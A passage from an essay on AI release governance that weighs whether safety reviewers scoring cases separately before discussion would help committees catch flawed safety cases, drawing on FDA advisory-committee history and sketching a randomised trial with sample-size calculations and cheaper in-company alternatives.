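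The effect of separate scoring on releases depends on how often leaders accept a committee's recommendations, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10 of every 100 safety cases contain a fatal flaw, and separate scoring raises the share of flaws that committees find from 50% to 70%, or from five to seven. If committees recommend against release in half of the cases with these two additional flaws, and leaders accept half of those recommendations, separate scoring changes 0.5 decisions per 100. A company that made ten release decisions a year would avoid one flawed release every 20 years. If leaders accepted every recommendation, it would avoid one every ten years.

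With these invented numbers, the leaders' power to overrule halves the benefit. One avoided disaster in 20 years could easily justify a few hours of private scoring before each meeting. But nobody could detect such a small effect by watching one company's releases.

Defenders of recorded scores also reply that the record makes leaders less willing to overrule reviewers. Five written scores of 2 or 3 are harder for a chief executive to ignore than a doubt someone mentioned in a meeting, particularly if a board, a regulator or a court may read them later. Staff also have some power because they can resign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. With scores, leaders could see how many of their reviewers were unhappy before anyone resigned.

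The FDA's experience partly supports this reply. Approving aducanumab against its advisers' votes put the agency's reputation at risk. But an agency that fears overruling its advisers can also consult them less. Committee meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the FDA's failure to reconvene committees before controversial reversals as a way to manage this risk. Daval and colleagues are more cautious about the overall decline, and mention the cost of meetings and the pandemic as possible causes. An AI company could keep its leaders from avoiding advice in this way by requiring separate scores for every release, instead of letting them choose when to ask for scores.

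Separate scoring could also make reviewers easier to overrule. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA went against its committees more often when the members were divided. The divided cases may have been harder, but a leader who sees scores of 3, 7, 8, 8 and 8 can cite the four satisfied reviewers even if the one who gave the 3 is right. The record therefore needs to include that reviewer's reason as well as the score.

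### A trial that could answer the question

A randomised trial could test whether separate scoring helps committees find flaws and reject flawed safety cases. Researchers would write several realistic safety cases and plant a serious flaw in some of them, such as a test run on an outdated version of the model. They would then randomly assign panels of five reviewers to one of two procedures:

1. **Score first.** Each reviewer reads the case, scores fixed dimensions alone and writes down reasons. The panel then discusses the case and gives a verdict.
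2. **Talk first.** Each reviewer reads the same case for the same total time. The panel discusses it, then scores the same dimensions and gives a verdict.

Both groups should use the same score sheet, or a difference between them might come from the dimensions scored rather than the order of scoring and discussion. In both groups, someone playing the head of research could open the discussion with a confident endorsement, since this is the situation separate scoring is meant to improve.

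The first outcome is whether the panel's final report identifies the planted flaw. People who don't know which procedure the panel used should judge this without seeing the reviewers' private notes, because only one group would have written them before the discussion. The second outcome is the verdict, since a panel might find a flaw and still approve the case. The trial also needs sound cases, because a panel could avoid approving flawed ones by rejecting everything.

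If 50% of talk-first panels find the flaw, how many panels would the researchers need to detect a rise to 70%? The usual formula is

*n* per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.7:

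*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90.

The number depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Detection rises from 50% to | Panels per arm | Reviewers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 385 | about 3,850 |
| 70% | about 90 | about 900 |
| 80% | about 36 | about 360 |

Recruiting 900 people who can judge an AI safety case would be very hard, but fewer are needed if each panel reviews four flawed cases, along with some sound ones. A panel that is good at finding one flaw is probably good at finding others, so four results from one panel provide less information than one result from each of four panels. If results within a panel have a correlation of 0.3, the researchers need 90 × (1 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 4, or about 43, panels per arm. That is about 430 reviewers in total, which several companies, universities and government institutes might be able to recruit together.

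This trial would end with the committee's verdict. To learn whether leaders respond to the verdict, researchers could give the panels' reports to experienced managers and ask each to decide whether to approve a release. Some would see only the verdict, and others would also see the separate scores. However, these managers wouldn't lose customers to a rival by refusing, so they would probably find it easier to refuse than real leaders would.

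### Cheaper ways to find out

A company could study its own release decisions by having each reviewer submit a sealed verdict before the committee meets. The secretary would then compare the majority verdict with the committee's recommendation and the final release decision. If most reviewers had opposed a release but the committee supported it, the secretary could check whether someone had presented new evidence or people had simply followed the first speaker.

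These records would accumulate slowly. If the sealed majority matched the final decision in all of the first 12 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 22% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If it matched in all of the first 30, that upper limit would be about 10%. The comparison also can't show what would have happened without the sealed verdicts, because writing one may make a reviewer less willing to change position.

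The company could measure the effect on the decision more directly by asking the decision-maker to write down her intended decision before she opens the reviewers' scores. If she writes "release" and then postpones after reading the scores, the company has a record of the change, which the FDA studies lack. She might stick to her first answer to appear consistent, or record a vague one to keep her options open. Someone outside her reporting line should therefore keep the notes, and she should give a reason for her final decision whether or not she changes her mind.

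Companies could also randomise the order of scoring and discussion in real release decisions. A coin toss would determine whether the committee scored before or after its discussion, and several companies would pool their results. At a combined 20 decisions a year, reaching 180 would take about nine years. Including minor updates would speed this up, though a committee may behave differently when less is at stake. Companies could get results sooner by planting a flaw in a copy of a real safety case and revealing it before anyone acts on the verdict. This would also show each company what its own reviewers miss.
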